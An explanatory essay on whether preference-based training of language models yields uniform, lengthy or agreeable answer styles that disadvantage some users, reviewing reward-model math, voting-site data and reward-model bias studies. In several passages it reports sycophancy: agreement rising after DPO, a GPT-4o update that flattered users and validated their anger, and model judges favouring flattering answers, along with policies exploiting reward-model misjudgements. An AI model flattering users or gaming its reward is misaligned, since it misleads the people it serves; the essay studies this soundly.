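# Whether preference-based training produces response styles that systematically disadvantage some users

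## Preference-based training and the claim about response style

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. These judgements may come from paid workers or other language models. The companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use this training, together with other methods, to turn a program that only continues text into one that answers questions.

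These judgements also shape how long the answers are, how they are formatted and how readily they agree with the user. One hypothesis is that preference-based training rewards long, agreeable and comprehensive answers, gives everyone much the same style, and so serves some users worse than others. Gârbacea (2026) comes closest to stating this in full, arguing in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that pooled preferences tune a model for an "average user" who may not exist. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and communication style then gets a poor fit on all three. The case rests largely on how developers train these models.

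### From raw text to an assistant

Developers first pretrain a neural network, adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and the intermediate versions from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main pretraining phase. For the larger of the two models, pretraining and its follow-up phases took about 47 days, and all the later stages together took about nine.

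A pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it may respond to a question with more questions, since many web pages continue that way. Developers address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes SFT as teaching the model to produce answers in the right shape. The examples also have their own style. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for everyday chat, Ettinger and colleagues replaced example answers from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The model could therefore pick up some of GPT-4.1's style before preference-based training began.

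A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that a pair does not record why the judge preferred an answer or how strongly. A worker who picks the longer answer because it gets a date right produces the same label as a worker who picks it because it looks thorough.

### From comparisons to scores

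Developers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first train a reward model on the preference pairs. Its job is to give any answer a single score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual way of connecting scores to choices, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher than B, it wins about 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 points higher, about 88%. Developers find the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

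If judges pick the more heavily formatted of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, the best-fitting scores put that answer one point ahead, whether or not the formatting helped anybody. The formula also has no term for the person judging, so a 73% win rate could mean that everyone leans mildly towards the more formatted answer, or that 73% of people always pick it and the rest never do.

In the reinforcement learning stage the model in training, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pushed without limit, the policy would end up producing whatever text scores highest, including text that the reward model misjudges. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues give the policy that strikes the best possible balance between score and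 penalty:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The symbols read as follows:

- x is the prompt and y is one possible answer to it.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the trained policy gives answer y to prompt x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, normally the model as SFT left it.
- r(x,y) is the score of that answer to that prompt.
- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty: the larger it is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point.
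- exp is the exponential function, and ∝ means "proportional to": the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1.

At its ideal endpoint, training multiplies the probability of each answer the starting model might give by a factor that grows steeply with the answer's score. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a plain answer or a formatted one, and the formatted one scores one point higher. With β at 1, the trained model gives the formatted answer 73% of the time, the same rate at which judges prefer it. With β at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99.99%. A moderate preference among judges can thus lead the model to use one style almost every time, though real training runs may not reach this endpoint.

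Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that an answer's score depends on how much more probable it is under the trained policy than under the starting model. The rescaling constant is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can then train the policy directly on preference pairs, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. DPO still uses a single score for everyone, now implicit in the policy, so dropping the reward model does not by itself protect users whose tastes differ from the majority's.

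A further stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), does not use preferences. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and the policy receives a reward if so. Tone mostly does not affect the reward, so a curt solution and a chatty one receive the same reward if both reach the right number.

### Who does the judging now

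Training a model on people's comparisons of answers is only part of current practice. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), the standard recipe in 2022 and 2023 was SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning. By 2024, open projects had settled on SFT, DPO and RLVR, while closed ones ran many rounds of RLHF. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, and in 2026 developers began training many specialist models and merging them back into one. Projects aimed at reasoning and agent work with checkable outcomes now often skip preference tuning, according to *What Broke & Why*.

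Makers of general assistants still use preferences in training, along with much else. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, synthetic data from other models, and chats that users have submitted through thumbs and feedback buttons. The model's system card adds that Anthropic engages crowd workers for "preference selection". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mix for ChatGPT, with rewards that reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

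Preference pairs can be made without human judgments. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues took many of the chosen answers from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller relative, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming the large model's answers would be better. For other pairs, GPT-4.1 acted as judge. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that all these training signals are simplified proxies for what developers want. Human labels reduce varied values to one number, labels from a model reproduce that model's biases, and automatic checks cover only what a program can verify. Any claim about "what people reward" therefore has to account for these substitutes for human judgment too.

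### Response style and default style

Response style means the features of an answer other than its factual content, including length, formatting, tone, directness and readiness to agree. Default style is the style a model uses when the user has not asked for a particular one.

Lambert's *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to a textbook on RLHF, compares how two versions of one model, Tülu 3 70B, answered the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The version trained with SFT alone replied with four paragraphs of plain prose covering a definition, the idea behind the method, its benefits and its difficulties. The version also trained with DPO began with two paragraphs of prose, followed by a numbered list of five points with bold labels, a bulleted list of applications, a numbered list of challenges and a closing paragraph. The two replies contain similar information.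 The question didn't specify a format, so each reply shows a default style. The second reply was longer, even though the developers had used a form of DPO with length control.

Lambert does not regard this as a defect, arguing that style affects how valuable information is to a reader and that well-judged preference training makes models easier and more pleasant to use. This argument is persuasive, since a numbered list can help someone who is following instructions step by step, and length is a problem only when the extra text adds nothing. Lambert also accepts that developers train these models to match the average preferences of many labellers, and that not every user prefers longer answers.

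### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the hypothesis has four links:

1. People, or the models and rules that stand in for them, reward certain styles when they compare answers.
2. Training on those comparisons strengthens the rewarded styles in the model.
3. Everyone who uses the model receives much the same style.
4. The cost of that style falls on identifiable users.

The full claim needs all four links to hold, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. Someone who gives each link an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together about a 41% chance.

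The claim that judges reward particular styles fails if they choose on content and the style is only correlated with it, or if their choices express no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labellers often answer without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent labellers from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Judgements of style may be either more or less consistent than these ratings of harm, but recorded choices are still weaker evidence of preference than they appear.

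Whether preference-based training strengthens a rewarded style evidently depends partly on how developers choose the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement, meaning agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy, more than doubled in the smaller Olmo 3 model after DPO and persisted through RLVR. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that chosen answers tended to be longer than rejected ones, so for chat data they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote markedly shorter answers.

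The claim assumes that users get a uniform response style, which is the part product design can most easily change. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in 2025 when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, OpenAI conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference". It pointed to custom instructions, where users describe how they want the assistant to behave, and promised a choice of several default personalities. Users who ask for two sentences will often get them. But these settings help only people who find them and can describe what they need, so the default still matters.

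A uniform response style might disadvantage many users slightly, or different users on different days. A hurried engineer may want a one-line answer at work and a leisurely explanation at home. The hypothesis holds only if the style repeatedly disadvantages people whom an observer could identify in advance, for instance by their first language, schooling or disability.

### What counts as a disadvantage

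Suppose someone asks an assistant how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge and receives six paragraphs on food safety, with the answer in the fourth. One reader may dislike the length but still read the answer and lose a few seconds. Another spends more effort, either working slowly through all six paragraphs or writing two more messages to get a plain figure. A third gets a worse result, because they give up before the fourth paragraph, guess, and eat rice that has gone off.

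The strong form of the claim is that preference-based training produces a systematic disadvantage, meaning that an identifiable group predictably has lower comprehension, accuracy or task success, or has to put in more effort. Only extra effort and worse results support this claim. Dislike of a response style supports the weaker claim that some people would prefer a different one. Gârbacea moves between the two claims. Much of the argument concerns unmet preferences, but Gârbacea also mentions the burden on users who must keep rewording their prompts to get the behaviour they want.

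Users can also like answers that serve them poorly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after small-scale tests in which users seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger. Many of those users would have said they were satisfied if surveyed.

The most common defence of current assistants, which Gârbacea calls the "good enough" argument, is that hundreds of millions of people use them and most seem satisfied. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried the alternative, and that averages hide the people who fare badly. This is a fair objection to treating satisfaction as proof that nobody is disadvantaged, but it is not evidence that some users are. To find that evidence, researchers have to measure what different people understood, how long they took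 and what they got right.

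## What people reward when they compare two answers

Public websites now collect large numbers of votes on pairs of AI answers, so researchers can check directly whether people reward particular styles. One of these sites is Compar:IA, which the French government opened in October 2024. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor either continues the conversation or votes for the better answer. The site then reveals which models wrote the answers. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that visitors are unpaid and need no account, and that fewer than 6% of queries use the site's suggested prompts. Many of the voters come through schools and universities, so they are not a cross-section of France.

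### Votes on Compar:IA

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 French-language votes from the site, leaving out ties, and compared 116 models. Because visitors kept chatting after voting in 11.2% of conversations, the researchers measured length, formatting and vocabulary only in the text on the screen at the moment of the vote.

They used a method called style control. It takes the Bradley-Terry formula, with a strength for each model in place of a score for each answer, and adds the differences in style between the two answers:

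P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the models that wrote answers A and B. Each Δ is the difference between the answers on one style feature, such as the number of bold phrases, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is a coefficient that gives the change in the odds of winning that goes with that difference. The regression estimates all of these together, so γ describes how a feature goes with winning after allowing for which models wrote the answers.

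LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) brought the method to AI leaderboards. LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena, the best-known voting site (later renamed LMArena), and wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. In its regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of lists (0.031), and headers and bold text had lower coefficients still. Adjusting for these features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was hard to separate from a preference for longer answers.

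The French votes show the same overlap. The table gives Zilinskas and colleagues' estimates of the change in the odds of winning associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
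| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

Vocabulary variety here means the share of different words in a moving 50-word window, a measure that hardly depends on answer length. Higher variety could reflect richer writing, or just more technical terms and specific detail. Three readability measures added little.

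These effects are modest, and votes depend mostly on other things. If two answers would otherwise win equally often, 11.0% higher odds raise one answer's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, and 16.8% higher odds raise it to 53.9%. Adding length and language to a regression that already included formatting increased the share of votes it classified correctly from 63.5% to 64.2%.

Small style preferences can still reorder a ranking, because some models use far more formatting than others in every answer. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more. The heavily formatted gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and the more concise gpt-5.3 rose 43. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, which uses somewhat different data, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

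Length mattered much more when answers were short. Among answers below the median length, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Voters seem to penalize short answers more than they reward very long ones.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) re-analysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people wrote prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the strongest association among the twelve features measured. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher. In later turns, where both answers came from the same model, the association with length fell to 1.84 points.

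Participants in PRISM also wrote comments, in which 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and 7% for shorter ones. These figures come from the researchers' coding rules, which missed many indirect requests. But the median answer in PRISM was 57 words, and people who wanted more than that in 2023 may not want more than the several hundred words an assistant often writes today.

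### Why a coefficient does not show bias

Suppose someone asks two models how to get red wine out of a carpet. Both suggest blotting the stain and dabbing it with white vinegar, but one also suggests testing a hidden patch first and using cooler water if the carpet is wool. The voter prefers this longer answer. A regression on length would attribute some of that preference to length, although the voter may have chosen the answer because their carpet was wool.

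The main difficulty in interpreting any of the coefficients above is that the style people prefer may come with better content. A longer answer has more room for exceptions, examples and reasons, which may improve it. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the emotional tone of answers to style control and warned that positive answers might also be better ones.

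Readers treat length as a sign of substance. In PRISM, participants rated longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. They may have been right, or they may have mistaken length for content. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, because nobody independently checked how factual the answers were.

One indirect test is to compare the rankings with measures of ability that do not depend on votes. If style were misleading voters, removing its contribution should bring a ranking closer to those measures. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with seven benchmarks and did not find that improvement. For the 38 models they could match to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the raw ranking correlated at 0.717 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it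 to 0.635. The formatting adjustment reduced the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though each of these reductions was small enough to be due to chance. The full adjustment reduced it on six of the seven.

The result is evidence against the common assumption that a style-controlled ranking is the true ranking with a bias removed. It is weaker evidence that style signals quality, because these benchmarks mostly test difficult science, mathematics and programming, and a model could do very well on them while padding its answers to everyday questions. The main comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that moved furthest on the live leaderboard. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems sensible while nobody knows which ranking is better.

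An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the content of an answer fixed and randomly changing its presentation. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running such trials, and the French researchers were still calling for them in September 2026. Other researchers have altered answers on a smaller scale. For example, Wu and Aji used answers with intentional flaws in *Style Over Substance*.

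### When clinicians choose

A medical answer can be clear and thorough but still dangerous, so in medicine it matters more which qualities people's preferences reflect. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blind comparisons of answers from 13 models, made by more than 700 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians picked the better of two answers and also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A negative score meant the answer could mislead or harm.

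The preferred answers were longer than the rejected ones but often no safer. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on harmlessness 46.0% of the time, and no higher on accuracy 39.0% of the time. In 19.8% of comparisons, it had no advantage on any of the safety criteria. Preference was also a poor guide to safety across models. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received negative harmlessness scores in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This comparison is rough because different specialties tested different models on different cases.

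Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety, but their data support a milder conclusion. The cases in which the chosen answer scored no higher were nearly all ties. Clinicians chose the answer they had scored as more harmful in only 4.0% of comparisons, and the less accurate one in 2.1%. These figures imply that the chosen answer was safer in 54% of comparisons, and that clinicians picked the safer answer about 93% of the time when the two harmlessness scores differed. The same clinician gave both the scores and the preference, which probably makes the agreement look better than it is. Even so, the results do not suggest that good presentation led clinicians to prefer dangerous advice.

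The ties are still a problem for training. Harmlessness scores were equal in about 42% of comparisons, so something else decided the choice, but the resulting preference pair records a winner anyway. Length may have influenced these choices. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted preferences slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-R² of 0.588 against 0.551, where higher means a better fit). The researchers call the first group "surface" features, but the label is misleading because clinicians rated clarity and completeness, and a complete answer about a drug may be the one that mentions a dangerous interaction. The analysis does not show how much length contributed by itself.

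### How firm the judgements are

All of this assumes that voters actually hold the preferences their votes express, which Ghafouri and colleagues doubt. In their study, removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of the majority harm verdicts. Those raters tended to give lower harm scores, by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, so adding more raters like them would not cancel the error.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at PRISM, where some people rated nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of these ratings, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant rated an identical exchange, in which the user says hello and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and so probably had no settled view of it.

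In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 participants each compared pairs of AI answers side by side, then explained their choices on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star, praised the specific and accurate information in the swapped answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

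This shows less about the original choices than it seems to, because someone can choose for a good reason and forget the answer a minute later, particularly when they don't care about the topic. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%, which is a more direct sign of weak preferences.

Purely random votes favour neither answer, so they make a style coefficient understate any real lean, and they cannot explain a steady lean towards bold text across more than 130,000 votes. But people who make up a judgement on the spot have to base it on something, and they can see length and formatting before reading a word. Some of the measured taste for thorough-looking answers could come from people who have no real preference between the two and pick the one that looks as if more work went into it.

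Harm ratings are also an imperfect guide to style judgements. Rating harm requires people to apply contested values, while choosing between a rambling answer and a clear one may be much easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferences are probably stable when one answer is clearly better. The 18.6% figure therefore does not estimate how many style judgements are unreliable.

Some evidence suggests that at least some people have lasting preferences about length, rather than making them up as they compare answers. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when rating later answers, while those who had asked for longer answers gave it more.

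### What the comparison task may favour

The way developers collect preferences could help thorough-looking answers win, even if people would choose differently in ordinary use. There are three plausible reasons, and researchers have tested them to very different degrees.

Paid raters often judge answers to questions that they did not ask. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), more than 6,400 people compared answers to prompts that other users had sent to chatbots. Such raters don't know whether the original user wanted a quick figure or a full explanation, so they may plausibly choose the comprehensive answer because it seems safer. But this can't fully explain the preference for length, because visitors to Compar:IA and participants in PRISM mostly judged answers to prompts they had written themselves, and longer, more formatted answers still did better. None of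 these researchers had both the people who asked the questions and strangers judge the same answers, so whether strangers prefer length more strongly remains untested.

Paid raters also follow instructions. Under the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines, raters were supposed to prefer answers that formatting made more readable and mark down answers with missing information. Length by itself was usually not supposed to affect the ranking, but in a tie raters were supposed to slightly prefer the shorter answer. Some of the reward for formatting in such data therefore reflects the developer's policy, which the developer could change. Even so, 31.2% of the raters' written justifications referred to length, using a word such as "concise", "detailed" or "thorough".

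A second possible reason is that raters see two answers next to each other. Someone who reads a short answer alone may never notice that it leaves out a useful exception, but the omission becomes obvious beside a longer answer that includes it. The extra reading also counts less against the longer answer, because the rater has to look through both anyway. None of these studies tested this explanation by showing people the same answers singly and in pairs.

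The closest evidence comes from longer conversations on Compar:IA. In a regression that included length and language, a response with one standard deviation more bold text had 15.8% higher odds of winning when visitors voted after a single question, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that formatting may matter less when voters have more information. The association with length fell less, from 10.9% to 7.7%, and that drop could be due to chance. Visitors also chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully from the start.

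The third reason is that raters usually don't have to act on the answer. Researchers have come closer to testing this reason than the others. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, asked 126 people to solve multi-step mathematics and trivia questions using plans written by language models. Participants first saw two plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer faster or more accurately. They then received one of the two at random and tried to use it. The researchers measured how often people succeeded and how long they took, adjusting for differences in skill.

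People's preferences matched the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, barely better than chance. Participants did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had rejected, so individual taste does not explain why people often preferred the less helpful plan. The researchers examined 129 of these cases and concluded that people had missed flaws, trusted steps that looked appealing and avoided unfamiliar methods. This is good evidence that people can misjudge what will help them, at least on questions with a definite answer.

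Balepur and colleagues found that participants tended to prefer shorter plans, which does not support the idea that people are always swayed by length. However, brevity did not predict which plans helped. People may value brevity more when they know they will have to carry out the steps themselves, but the experiment could not test this because it had no second group that judged the same plans without having to use them.

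## What reward models learn from those comparisons

Preference pairs record which answer won but not why. If winning answers often contain lists, a reward model can predict the winners better by scoring lists higher, and it may do so even where a list adds nothing. In that case, list formatting is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with good answers in the data but does not itself make an answer better.

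A reward model can therefore predict people's choices well and still rely on style more than they do. To detect this, researchers have to compare the model's preferences with people's on answers that differ, as far as possible, only in style.

### Changing one feature at a time

The simplest way to check whether a reward model favors longer answers is to compare the average scores of long and short answers in a large set. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains why this misleads. If the negative film reviews in a dataset contain more typos, comparing them with positive reviews also measures the effect of typos. A reward model that ignores sentiment could then appear to reward positive sentiment, and collecting more reviews of the same kind would not fix this.

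What researchers want is a causal effect, meaning how much the score would change if one feature of an answer changed and everything else stayed the same:

effect = average of [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

Here x is a prompt, r is the reward model's score, and y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature. Ordinary data does not contain pairs that differ only in that feature, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write them. But GPT-4o also corrects spelling when told to change only the sentiment. Comparing an original with its rewrite would count the effect of better spelling as an effect of sentiment.

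Their solution, the RATE protocol, is to rewrite twice. For length, it works like this:

1. Take an answer, for example a short one.
2. Have a language model make it longer and change nothing else.
3. Have the language model make that longer version short again, and change nothing else.
4. Score the two rewrites and subtract the short one's score from the long one's.
5. Repeat for many answers and take the average.

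The comparison leaves out the original answer and uses only the two rewritten versions. Both have the rewriter's clean spelling and typical phrasing, so these cancel out in the subtraction.

To test the protocol, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its score, so the estimated effect should have been close to zero. Comparing averages, or comparing originals with single rewrites, wrongly indicated that an initial vowel lowered the score, and the error grew as they added more typos. The estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. For example, one review full of typos scored −7.6, and both of its rewrites scored −5.6.

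The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whichever way it changes the feature, and that they add to the score separately from the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because the rewriter has to find something to add when lengthening an answer and choose what to cut when shortening it, so some difference in content probably remains.

When Reber and colleagues applied the protocol to several of the best reward models of 2024, length had a much smaller effect than the comparison of averages had indicated. They suggest that much of what researchers had called length bias came from poor measurement.

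### Reward models compared with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the RATE protocol to compare reward models' preferences with people's. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they made pairs of answers to 100 queries. Most queries were real user questions, but for sycophancy they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

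Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Paid English speakers in the United States and Britain judged all the pairs except those on vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise. Four reward models, all trained on a public collection of preference pairs called Skywork, and three general language models judged the same pairs.

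The comparison uses two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher score. People have a skew too, and a reward model that reflects their preferences should match it, whether or not it is 50%.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the human majority favour different answers.

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If people choose the flattering answer in half the pairs and the reward model scores it higher only in the other half, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

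The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. They scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices, and the average correlation across the five features was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

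List formatting was the exception. The reward models scored the version with lists higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people preferred it about as often, and the models disagreed with people on only 12.6% of pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models favored the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs.

People disliked the longer versions, even though longer answers did better in the Compar:IA votes and the PRISM ratings. The difference is probably that ordinary long answers often contain more information, while a rewriter told only to add length mostly adds padding. People can value the information and dislike the padding, but a reward model that has learned to treat length as a sign of information scores both higher.

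The length result is less solid than it looks, because the judges hardly agreed. The study's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 66.7%, so it cannot fall below 66.7%. For length it was 71.9%, which implies that only about 16% of votes were unanimous. Three people choosing randomly between two options would all agree 25% of the time, although these judges could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer. No reward model could closely match such a noisy majority. Still, random votes would have given a human skew near 50%, so the actual skew of 33.7% suggests that the judges did dislike padding.

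Skew also measures how often a feature raises the score, but not by how much. If two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus for lists makes the one with a list score higher every time.

### From training data to scores, and a repair

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the preference pairs in Skywork to see where these tendencies came from. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time.

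Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% win rate corresponds to a bonus of about 0.64 points. Real answers differ in many ways, so a bonus of this size decides only some comparisons. The controlled pairs differ in little else, so the same bonus could decide nearly all of them. The rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the test therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models exaggerated the preference.

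The jargon result is better evidence of a spurious feature. The training data slightly favored jargon, yet people rejected it in about four out of five controlled pairs. In real answers, technical terms often come with expertise. One of the researchers' example rewrites changes healthy blood pressure to "hemodynamic homeostasis", which adds technical vocabulary without adding expertise.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to reduce the skew by training the reward models further on counterexamples. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer marked as better. They used 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard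 test of reward models, hardly changed.

The averages conceal large differences between features, as the changes in percentage points show:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
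| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly more than chance. For structure and sycophancy, the reward models may have moved slightly further from people's preferences. This is to be expected, because every added pair trains the model to give responses with the feature lower scores, even when people like the feature. Developers who want to remove a style bias first need to know how much of the style people want.

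### Language models as judges

When a language model labels preference pairs, as GPT-4.1 did for some of Olmo 3's, its biases enter the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that they picked the more sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models did not show this bias, so replacing human labels with a model's could add sycophancy.

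Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges pairs with the same content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, 53%. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but a judge that picks markdown 97% of the time is probably well above it. These two people also cared less about formatting than the people in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who liked lists nearly as much as the reward models did. Whether model judges exaggerate a human taste for formatting may depend on the kind of formatting and on which people they are compared with.

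The judges differed in whether they preferred longer answers. Soumik had them compare answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long, and scored each judge by subtracting the share of choices for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. The scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five nearly always picked a complete answer over one that had been cut off. A developer's choice of judge could therefore determine whether the training data rewards padding. Judges that handle images as well as text also vary, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that some strongly favour wordier versions of equivalent answers.

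### When style competes with correctness

A harder test is to give the worse answer the better style, to see whether style can outweigh content. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports results of this kind from a benchmark called RM-Bench. A reward model with 70 billion parameters, which led the RewardBench ranking in December 2025, identified the better answer 92.8% of the time when that answer also had the better style. When the worse answer had the better style, the model's accuracy fell to 52.4%, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of two smaller reward models fell from 86.7% to 45.7% and from 88.4% to 49.8%.

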